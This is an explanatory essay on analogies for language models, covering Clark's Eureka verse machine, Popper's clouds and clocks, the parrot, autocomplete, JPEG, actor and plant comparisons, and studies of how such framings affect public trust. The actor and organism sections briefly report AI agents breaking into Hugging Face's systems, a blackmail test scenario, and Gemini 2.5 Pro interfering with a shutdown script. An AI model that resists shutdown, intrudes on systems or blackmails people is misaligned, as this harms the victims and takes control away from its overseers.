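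*John Clark's Latin Verse Machine* (Sharples, 2023) describes how the device works. The machine has six wooden drums inside, one for each word in the line. Rows of stiff wires stick out of each drum, and each row spells a word. Forty-seven wooden staves hang above the drums, each with the alphabet running down it. The staves slowly drop until they land on the wires. A shorter wire lets a stave fall further, so the window shows a letter later in the alphabet, and so five wires of the right lengths can spell "DENSA". The staves then rise again, and a weight-driven mechanism spins each drum. A spring-loaded roller stops each drum with another row of wires on top. The whole cycle takes about a minute.

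| Drum | Kind of word | Rhythm | Different words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adjective | long short short | 15 | *impia* (wicked) |
| 2 | Noun | long short | 16 | *verba* (words) |
| 3 | Adverb | short long | 16 | *domi* (at home) |
| 4 | Verb | long long long | 18 | *conjungunt* (connect) |
| 5 | Noun | long short short | 19 | *crimina* (crimes) |
| 6 | Adjective | long short | 20 | *mala* (evil) |

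Multiplying the numbers of words gives 26,265,600 possible lines. Reading down the rhythm column gives the metre of classical epic, the hexameter, which has six feet:

long short short | long short short | long long | long long | long short short | long short

Clark meant all the words on a drum to have the same rhythm, so that any of them could replace any other without spoiling the metre.

Clark took the pattern of adjectives, nouns, adverb and verb from a booklet that John Peter had published in 1677. Peter's readers chose a six-digit number and used it to count through six grids of letters, each of which hid nine words. P. A. Nuttall wrote to *The Athenaeum* magazine that a schoolboy could do the same as Clark's machine by writing words on slips of paper and drawing one from each of six piles. Clark replied that his machine composed from separate letters, not ready-made words.

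Each was partly right. Every letter on the Eureka has its own wire, so Clark could have made it spell other words by changing the wires' lengths. But the machine never puts letters together in a new order while it runs. Its algorithm is to take one word from each of six lists, and Peter's grids and Nuttall's slips of paper carry out the same algorithm by other means.

### What the drums explain

Someone who knows Clark's lists can explain a good deal about any line the Eureka produces. The line scans because of the rhythms in the table, and it is grammatical because the kinds of word always come in the same order. It sounds solemn because Clark generally chose gloomy words, which also helps chance combinations seem meaningful.

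The lists also explain the machine's mistakes. Sharples cites D. W. Blandford, writing in 1963, as finding that *puto*, *cito* and *mala* have syllables of the wrong length, although Clark claimed that the machine could produce only hexameters. The line about wicked words, which ends in *mala*, is therefore faulty. *Puto* and *cito* are among the 16 words on drum 3, and *mala* is one of the 20 on drum 6. The share of possible lines without any of them is 14/16 × 19/20, or 83%, so about one line in six doesn't scan.

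Clark also said the machine had never repeated a line. If every line is equally likely, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 6,000 lines, or 100 hours at one line a minute. That is about two weeks of the exhibition's opening hours, not counting the time needed to wind the machine. If some lines are more likely than others, repeats should come sooner. Unless Clark kept a record of every line, he was probably wrong.

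A spectator could learn the lists without opening the cabinet. If each row of wires is equally likely to end up on top, she has a better than 99% chance of seeing every word within 200 lines, which takes less than three and a half hours. From those 104 words and their places in the line, she could then work out all 26 million possible lines. She might also guess that each letter falls a different distance, because an A would settle in its window before a V.

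She would still not know why drum 6 stopped at *mala* on a particular pull of the rope, which depends on physical details such as friction and temperature. She would also find no part that connects the word *crimina* with crimes. Clark wrote that each line is "conceived in the mind of the machine" when the drums come to rest, before any letters appear. He was right that the drums have determined the line by then, but he also said the machine had no intention and no consciousness of its own existence.

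### The Eureka and a language model

Every step in a language model is mechanical, including the sampling that picks each token. People who call a model "clockwork" are right if they mean that nothing else intervenes.

Partly for that reason, people may forget that they are making a comparison. Baria and Cross (2021), discussing comparisons between computers and brains in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, quote an earlier writer's warning that metaphors are most dangerous when people forget they are metaphors. A comparison between a language model and clockwork is even easier to take literally, because the model does run on a machine.

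The comparison doesn't hold for how the parts got their jobs. Clark chose the length of every wire to spell a word he had in mind. Developers chose the general jobs of attention and the MLPs, but nobody chose which features in Claude would represent Texas. Alberts describes how AI research turned in the 1990s from hand-written rules to methods that find patterns in examples. Clockwork is a good analogy for a program with hand-written rules, such as the chess engine, but a poor one for what a language model has learned.

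This difference affects what one can learn by taking the system apart. In 1950, almost a century after Clark's death, a clockmaker and an engineer who serviced typewriters and sewing machines got the Eureka working again. The shape and position of a lever or ratchet often show what it is for, even when its maker cannot be asked. A weight in a neural network is a number, and the number does not show what the weight is for. Researchers have worked out some learned procedures, such as those for adding hours on a clock face, but they had to do experiments to find them. Other procedures may turn out to be readable too, but the comparison with clockwork gives no reason to expect it.

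The Eureka's drums also work independently, so an engineer can study them one at a time and put the results together. If someone removed drum 6, the first five words would appear as before. In a language model, a component works on numbers that earlier components have changed. Google DeepMind's team noted that when researchers disable one component, others may compensate.

The Eureka's only input is the pull of the rope. A spectator can't request a verse about the sea, and the chance that a line ends in *mala* is about one in 20 whatever the first five words are. A language model's probabilities for the next word, by contrast, depend on all the text before it. Two hundred outputs were enough to learn the Eureka's lists, but a language model has no such lists, and a new prompt can produce probabilities that no earlier output revealed.

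In August 1845 Clark did tell his sister that another machine could take a hundred or so of the Eureka's lines, make millions of new ones from them, and so on. As far as the surviving letter shows, this was only speculation. A language model similarly uses its earlier output each time it adds a token to its text.

Although the Eureka is clockwork, it is less repeatable than a language model. An engineer who fixes a model's input, random numbers and order of arithmetic will get the same text again. Nobody can give the Eureka's drums exactly the same kick to repeat yesterday's line, although a reader of Peter's booklet could repeat a line by choosing the same six digits. How well people understand a system is therefore different from how repeatable it is. The Eureka is much easier to understand than Claude, even though nobody can predict its next line.

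Faults in the Eureka are easy to classify and repair. If the wire for the D in "DENSA" wore down a little, the stave would fall further and the window would show "EENSA". A mechanic could trace this malfunction to one wire. The word *mala* is a design mistake, since the machine displays it as Clark intended. He could have corrected it by replacing one row of wires, which would have changed only the lines that end in *mala*. By contrast, when researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the edit changed its responses to some prompts about the tower but not others.

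A line that scans but makes no sense is harder to classify. Clark wanted his verses to contain "idea or intelligence", but he built no part to ensure this. A false answer from a language model is similar, because developers want true answers but did not build a part that guarantees them. Sharples also asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, for original Latin verse and got well-formed Latin in the wrong metre. Newer models may well do better, but they would have to learn the metre, which Clark built into his lists.

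None of these comparisons shows that a language model understands nothing. There are good reasons to say that the Eureka does not understand Latin, because it never responds to what a word means and its choice of one word has no effect on the others. These reasons don't apply to every machine. Claude has features for Texas that help determine its answer about a state capital, and the Eureka has nothing comparable. One can still deny that this amounts to understanding, but one would need an argument about what those features lack.

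William Hodgson, who saw the Eureka in 1845, joked that Clark had spent five years longer on it than it takes "to make a boy into a verse-making machine". English schools then made boys compose Latin verse, and many boys did so by looking up suitable words in textbooks. Such a boy might choose his words almost as mechanically as the Eureka and still understand Latin when he read it. Knowing that a person or a machine does one task mechanically does not tell us what else they can do.

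### Clouds and clocks

In his essay "Of Clouds and Clocks", the philosopher Karl Popper arranged physical systems on a scale. Almond and Genco (1977), in *Clouds, Clocks, and the Study of Politics*, describe the scale as running from disorderly, unpredictable "clouds" to orderly, predictable "clocks". The solar system, pendulums and cars are near the clock end. The weather, human societies and swarms of gnats are near the cloud end, with individual people and animals perhaps a little closer to the middle. Each gnat in a swarm flies at random but turns back when it strays too far from the rest.

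After Newton, many scientists came to believe that "all clouds are clocks", meaning that even the weather would be predictable if people understood it better. Quantum theory later persuaded many that even clocks are slightly unpredictable, like clouds.

A language model has no single place on this scale, because the scale combines whether an outcome is already fixed with whether anyone can predict it. These can differ, as with a double pendulum, which follows exact laws but soon becomes unpredictable. Once an engineer has fixed everything that varies between runs, a language model is like a clock in that only one text can follow. But anyone predicting an unfamiliar answer without running the model is in much the same position as a weather forecaster. The Eureka's set of possible lines is clock-like, although which line comes next is cloudy.

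Almond and Genco wanted political scientists to stop treating politics as clockwork. Researchers who studied American elections in the 1950s and early 1960s had concluded that people voted mainly by party and by their impression of the candidates. Data from the 1930s and late 1960s then showed that issues had mattered much more at those times. Almond and Genco explained that such regularities are short-lived because people remember and learn. Regularities in the behaviour of language models can also be short-lived. For example, o1 showed much less of GPT-4's weakness on rare tasks. This change occurred because researchers were testing another model with different weights, not because GPT-4 had learned from its mistakes.

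Popper wanted to explain how people's plans and reasons can affect what they do, and he thought chance did not help. In a passage reproduced on the website The Information Philosopher, he says that deciding by tossing a penny is nothing like making a rational decision, and adds that some computers have penny-tossing devices built in. On this view, drawing tokens at random does not make a language model more like a person who reasons, just as the kick to the drums does not make the Eureka more like one.

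Popper thought rational behaviour required something between a perfect cloud and a perfect clock, which he called "plastic control". A person's aims and theories guide what she does without forcing her, because she can criticise them and give them up. Combining chance with restrictions is not enough. The Eureka does that whenever its drums spin and stop at one of Clark's words, but it cannot review a line and reject it.

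A language model that writes out its reasoning can reject an earlier step and try another. This looks more like plastic control, but only if the criticism affects the answer. A researcher could test this by deleting or reversing the criticism, letting the model continue, and checking whether the answer changes.

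## Parrots, autocomplete, plants and other analogies

People compared minds with clockwork long before language models existed, but newer analogies are about these models in particular. Critics call them parrots, autocomplete or a blurry picture of the web, while people who build or study them often compare them with plants and animals. If Gentner is right about how analogies work, a listener who accepts one of these will infer things that nobody has told her. We can therefore judge each analogy by whether current models behave as it leads her to predict.

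The people who coined these phrases often meant something narrower than their listeners understood. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how such phrases become folk theories, informal explanations that guide how people treat a technology. A phrase begins as part of a particular argument, and people then reuse it as a complete account of what a model is.

### The stochastic parrot

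Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-writers introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021, in a paper on the dangers of building ever larger language models. "Stochastic" means that chance is involved. According to Lin, they were worried about scale, the sources of the training text, and the harm that human-sounding text from a machine can do. GenLaw's *Metaphors*, a guide to comparisons that came up in discussions of AI and the law, quotes their definition, which says that a model stitches together pieces of language from its training text according to how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

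Someone who thinks of a parrot will expect a model to repeat what it has often heard, and models do sometimes reproduce training text word for word. She will also expect it to fail at anything new, which is often wrong. The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives an early example in Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*. He compares two versions of GPT-3, a model from 2020, by their loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Turning the loss back into a probability gives

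smaller version: e^(−1.97) ≈ 14%
larger version: e^(−1.73) ≈ 17.7%.

The larger version was only slightly better at parroting text, but it subtracted three-digit numbers with 94.2% accuracy, compared with 9.2% for the smaller one.

Part of that jump may come from the scoring, because an answer counts only if every digit is right. If a model gets each of three digits right independently with probability q, it gets the whole answer right with probability q³. A rise in q from 45% to 98% would then produce the change. That is still a large improvement. There are about 800,000 possible pairs of three-digit numbers, so the larger version's training data is unlikely to have included most of the sums. More recently, Xiao and Yu's agents searched through documents about the Norwick Trials, a fictional event that a program generated for the experiment.

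The parrot analogy still has defenders. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) considers a model's reasonable-sounding advice about a faulty car, which concludes that the battery is the most likely cause. On this view, the model has no grasp of cars and has learned that people often end an explanation by naming the most likely cause. One could test this by changing the description, for example by adding that the headlights are as bright as usual. If the conclusion is only a conversational habit, the model should still name the battery.

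If the model changes its diagnosis correctly, a defender can still reply that its words don't refer to real cars, because it has never had any contact with one. This is a serious position in philosophy, but it no longer predicts any particular mistake, so a driver can't use it to decide whether to take the model's advice.

The parrot analogy encourages people to study the training text and gives them little reason to examine the network. Nerlich (2024), in *AI, LLMs and an explosion of metaphors*, quotes a social media user who complained that the analogy overemphasises statistics and neglects the "deep" structure inside these models. Someone guided by the analogy might miss the Texas features in Claude, for example.

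### Autocomplete

People who call a language model "glorified autocomplete" usually want to make it seem less magical. They have a better case than those who call it a parrot, because a model produces text by predicting one token at a time, much as a phone's autocomplete suggests the next word of a message.

The comparison also predicts some real mistakes, such as GPT-4o decoding "rakibo" as "ranker", much as a phone might correct an unusual surname to an ordinary word. It can suggest useful behavioural tests, such as those in which McCoy and colleagues compared common answers with rare ones.

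The analogy misleads listeners if they infer that a model cannot plan ahead, since Claude planned its rhymes. They might also infer that a model can never do better than the people whose text it learned from. On Windows on Theory, Barak gives AlphaGo as a counterexample. Its developers first trained it to predict human players' moves in the board game Go, and it then surpassed those players by practising against itself. Chat assistants also go through further training after learning to predict text.

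Lin adds that people often confuse a model with the product built around it. A product can search the web or run a program, then give the model the results and have it continue. He criticises a warning from the Association for Psychological Science that language models can write text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". The warning is true, but he thinks it encourages authors to see every such system as only generating text, when some can check a claim against published papers. He would rather ask how a given text was produced and who checked it.

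Defenders of the analogy can say that each step is still next-token prediction, however elaborate the output, and Lin agrees. But a chess player also makes one move at a time, and we can't tell from that how many moves ahead she looks.

### The blurry JPEG

In February 2023 the writer Ted Chiang described ChatGPT in the New Yorker as "a blurry JPEG of the web", referring to the image format that makes files smaller by throwing away detail. To make readers question ChatGPT's value, he asked how much use a blurry copy would be while they still had the original.

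The comparison suggests that a model will lose rare details first and fill the gaps with something plausible. This fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why models invent birthdays.

The JPEG analogy also suggests that every answer is a worse version of some existing page. Barak objects that ChatGPT already had 100 million users when Chiang wrote, so many people had found a use for it. This is weak evidence, since people might also find a convenient copy of the web useful. A better objection is that the small networks that learned clock-face addition gave correct answers to sums that were not in their training data, whereas a JPEG can't show a part of the scene that the camera never photographed. A model can also give different answers to the same question, unlike a JPEG, which looks the same every time.

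One reply is that the best way to compress a long list of sums is to store the rule for adding, so a good enough compressor would have to learn arithmetic. This is a good defence of comparing models with compression in general, but not with a JPEG in particular, because an image file isn't expected to learn arithmetic.

Lin discusses a related slogan, that a language model is "the average of the internet". People who believe it may think bland writing is unavoidable. He points out that a model learns a range of possible continuations, and that the prompt and settings such as temperature affect which ones users see. Developers can therefore make a model's writing more or less bland.

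### The actor

In 2023, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two co-authors proposed thinking of a chat assistant as playing a role. They wanted to let people say that an assistant "lied" or "wanted" something without assuming that the system playing the role was a liar or had wants of its own.

One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. An assistant that says it has thought of an object may not have settled on one. If the user has it redo its final answer several times, it may name different objects, all consistent with its earlier answers. This fits the actor analogy, because an actor can say "I've thought of something" without having done so. A model that reasons in writing before it replies could choose an object and stick to it, so newer assistants may behave differently.

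When researchers made Claude's reply begin by choosing an option it liked less, Claude usually went on to argue for that option. This also fits the analogy, since an actor handed that opening line would do the same.

However, an actor has a life offstage, and people may look for a "real" character behind the assistant. Shanahan and his co-writers reject this part of the comparison and hold that the model has no true self behind its roles. The training that makes a model polite and cautious also isn't like a costume that an actor can take off, because it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin, who treats language models as simulators of discourse, notes that some people make the related mistake of seeing this training as a filter that developers could remove from a neutral core.

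A performance can do harm, though the analogy might also lead a listener to think otherwise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into a real company's systems, whatever role they may have been playing. Shanahan and his co-writers had warned that a system playing the part of someone desperate to survive could be as dangerous as a person who really was.

The actor analogy favours behavioural tests, because the natural way to study an actor is to change the script and see what she does. But the audience can't always tell whether an actor believes her lines. Claude's refusal to blackmail anyone in one scenario did not show whether it had recognised the scenario as fictional, so Gurnee and colleagues looked inside the model to find out.

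### Plants, steam engines and organisms

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei credits his colleague Chris Olah with saying that people grow AI systems more than they build them, and compares this to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the soil and the light but doesn't decide where each leaf will go. The analogy is meant to explain how engineers can make something without knowing how it works. It correctly predicts that nobody at OpenAI could point to an instruction that made GPT-4 miscount a list.

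The plant analogy can mislead because plants keep growing, while a language model doesn't grow when people use it. In a survey reported in *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one American compared AI to a tree of knowledge because it was "continuously growing and expanding intelligence". But a model's weights stay fixed after training, and it appears to remember a user only if the product saves notes or old conversations and adds them to its input. The analogy can also understate the responsibility of developers, who choose the training text and which answers to reward. It works well if the people using it say they mean only how the network's procedures came about.

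Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls the comparison with plants a truism that is true. In October 2026, responding to Cammarata's essay on neurons, he added a comparison with steam engines. For a long time, people knew that steam engines worked but not why. Attempts to explain them led to thermodynamics, and Ball sees mechanistic interpretability as a similar attempt to explain neural networks. He expects that, if it succeeds, developers will be able to turn down the parts of a model that cause cheating or deception, instead of prodding the model and watching what happens.

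The steam engine shows that a useful machine can come before the theory that explains it. However, steam engine builders designed each part and knew what it was for, unlike the builders of language models. Thermodynamics describes an engine with a few quantities, such as heat, temperature and work, without tracking individual particles. This makes it at least as good a precedent for Hendrycks and Hiscott, who want to study large-scale patterns, as for researchers who want to know what every neuron does.

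One success doesn't show that the next attempt will succeed, and Ball doesn't claim that it does. He quotes Olah's remark that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", and says he wrote in 2024 that networks might never be perfectly explainable. He is more hopeful about Cammarata's approach because it applies the idea of growth by studying how each neuron's function developed during training.

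Other researchers compare networks with organisms in general. Futurism reported in January 2026 that Josh Batson of Anthropic had described his team's work as "very much a biological type of analysis" and said it was unlike mathematics or physics. The comparison prepares people for messy, piecemeal findings.

Futurism also compares sparse autoencoders to organoids, the miniature organs that biologists grow to study full-sized ones. This comparison is less apt, because an organoid does some of an organ's work on a small scale, whereas a sparse autoencoder only rebuilds another network's activations. The transcoders that Lindsey and colleagues put in place of Claude's MLPs would be a closer match.

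Comparing a model to an organism may also lead people to expect it to protect its own life. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interference with a shutdown script looked like a survival instinct, but clearer instructions stopped it. Unlike natural selection, which favours animals that survive, training favours whatever earns a good score.

Barak has similar doubts about calling AI a new species. Intelligence and the pursuit of one's own goals evolved together in humans, but he sees no reason they must go together in machines. He expects some future AI systems to be like individual creatures, but not most of them. He also rejects the idea that a system with a bigger "brain" would surpass people at everything, as humans surpass chimpanzees. Intelligence consists of many skills, and even among top mathematicians, nobody can prove every theorem the others can.

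Researchers can defend comparing AI systems to organisms as a guide to methods, without claiming anything about what a model wants. The comparison favours neither the study of mechanisms nor the study of behaviour. Kästner and Crook want to study a network's parts as biologists study organs, while Rahwan and colleagues want to observe machines as ethologists observe animals.

| Analogy | What it correctly suggests | What it wrongly suggests | What it encourages people to study |
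|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic parrot | Models sometimes repeat their training text | They fail at anything new | The training text |
| Autocomplete | Common wording can pull answers off course | They can't plan ahead | Behaviour, comparing common and rare answers |
| Blurry JPEG | They lose rare facts and fill the gaps | Every answer is a worse copy of a web page | The training text |
| Actor | They continue in the role a prompt sets up | A "real" character is hiding behind the role | Behaviour under different prompts |
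| Plant | Nobody wrote the procedures they learned | They keep growing as people use them | Mechanism |
| Organism | Parts have jobs that experiments can uncover | They want to survive | Mechanism or behaviour |

### What audiences do with an analogy

Researchers have also tested how such comparisons affect people. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, had 140 Americans plan a holiday with what they thought was a chatbot. Most participants first read that it was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. The rest read no description. Customer-support workers actually typed all the replies, without knowing which description each participant had seen.

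The table combines the toddler with the teenager, and the executive with the professional. The last row comes from a separate group of 80 people who read a description but never used the assistant.

| Average rating, out of 5 | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to go on using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
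| Willingness to try it at all | 1.50 | 2.95 |

People who expected little of the assistant were pleasantly surprised, but their low expectations would have put many of them off trying it. The competence suggested by the description accounted for about 12% of the variation in willingness to keep using the assistant and 34% of the variation in willingness to try it. These are ratings of what people intended to do, and nobody checked whether they did it.

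In a further study with 120 people, participants were most willing to keep using the assistant when it was described as a toddler, with an average rating of 4.42 compared with 3.35 for the trained professional. But the assistant was really a trained adult, so "toddler" was the least accurate description. A company that chose its analogies to satisfy its customers could therefore mislead them.

Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and got 11,790 usable answers. They sorted most of these into 20 groups. The largest were tools and brains, with about 10% each, followed by search engines at 9% and assistants and robots at 8%. Mirrors and other imitators made up 4%, and plants and other growing things 2%. Parrots, which are prominent in arguments among experts, did not have their own group.

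The share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34% over the period. Comparisons to friends, teachers and assistants became more common, and comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and use of AI tools together accounted for 12% of the variation in how much people trusted AI, and adding the metaphors raised this to 21%. This is a correlation. Calling AI a friend may lead people to trust it, or they may call it a friend because they already trust it.

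An experiment can separate these possibilities. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) made three videos of under five minutes, based on Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another as tools for particular tasks, and the third as companions. The researchers assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of the videos or none, then asked them how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions.

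On a seven-point scale, people who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own inferences, as Gentner's account predicts. The companion video did not make people trust a model's answers more. Trust was 4.31 after it and highest, at 4.77, after the tool video.

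Nine months later, a second experiment with 604 people found the same effect on beliefs. This time the participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of replies from an invented model called Theta, some of which contradicted themselves. The videos made no significant difference to how often people accepted Theta's answers overall, which was between 74% and 77% in every group. But people who had seen the machine video accepted 57% of the contradictory replies, compared with 62% among all participants. For consistent replies, the figures were 87% and 85%. Describing a model as a machine may therefore make people slightly more alert to contradictions.

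### Why an analogy can feel like understanding

In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched any of the three videos were more confident in their judgements about a model's mental capacities (an average of 4.95 out of seven) than people who had watched none (4.47). The videos encouraged different views of what a language model is, so the viewers' greater confidence can't mean that they had all come closer to the truth.

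The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a similar effect in 2002, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises their finding, people mistake familiarity with an object for knowledge of its mechanism. They think they know how a bicycle or a zip works until someone asks them to explain it in detail, and then their confidence collapses.

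An analogy could easily produce this illusion, because it replaces something strange with something familiar. Somebody who hears that ChatGPT is a blurry JPEG may feel she understands it, since she has seen plenty of blurry pictures. But she probably can't explain how JPEG compression determines which details to discard, in which case she has compared one thing she doesn't understand with another.

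Asking her to predict something would reveal the problem. *Irresponsible Counselors* also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who read explanations of an AI system's decisions felt they understood it, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. Studies by Khadpe, Cheng, Chen and their colleagues measured expectations, trust and reliance, but did not ask participants to predict a model's answers. To test an analogy directly, one could tell some people that GPT-4 is autocomplete and others that it is a parrot, then ask both groups whether it will decode a message better with a shift of 12 letters or 13.

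### Whether to do without analogies

Barak doesn't want to ban analogies, but he distrusts any article that says AI is nothing new because it is just like something else. He thinks modern AI is fundamentally new, and that nobody understands it well enough to predict its effects from a comparison. The business professor Ethan Mollick is also wary of analogies. In *Blinded by Analogies* (One Useful Thing, 2023), he wrote that people who thought of chatbots as robots expected them to be logical and accurate, and were disappointed when the chatbots made up facts. He found the models good at generating ideas, which people who thought of them as parrots or autocomplete were unlikely to expect.

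Mollick warned that even good analogies would soon be out of date, and one of his own examples supports him. He called AI a terrible search engine because it gave a single answer that was often wrong. GenLaw explains that a language model does not look anything up in its training text when it answers. That is still true of a model on its own, but many products now search the web and pass the results to the model, so comparing AI to a search engine is more accurate than it was.

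Some critics object mainly to comparisons with people. Making Science Public's *ai metaphor studies an overview* (2025) cites an article by Olivia Guest and others, who say that such metaphors humanise machines "while dehumanising us". Chen and colleagues' companion video led viewers to credit language models with more mental capacities, which gives some support to the claim that these metaphors humanise machines.

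Analogies would be hard to avoid entirely, because many technical terms began as comparisons. "Computer" used to mean a person whose job was to do calculations, and Alan Turing arrived at his mathematical model of computation by imagining such a person working with pencil and paper. "Neuron", "learning" and "attention" are also borrowed words, and they can mislead. GenLaw points out that "training" makes people think of a dog that masters one trick before moving on to the next, but developers did not usually arrange a model's training from easy skills to hard ones. Comparing models with children suggests that this ordering should help a great deal, but Barak had yet to see convincing evidence that it did.

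Barak recommends saying "this aspect of AI is like X", or naming the type of system and how people use it. A speaker could then say that a language model is like a plant in how its procedures arise, and like autocomplete in how it produces text. Using several analogies also gives researchers something to test when two of them lead to different predictions, as autocomplete and a human poet do about whether Claude plans its rhymes. But people may pick whichever analogy suits the conclusion they already favour. Chen and colleagues showed each viewer only one video, so we can't learn from their results what people believe after hearing several analogies, or whether people remember a warning about an analogy's limits as well as they remember the analogy.
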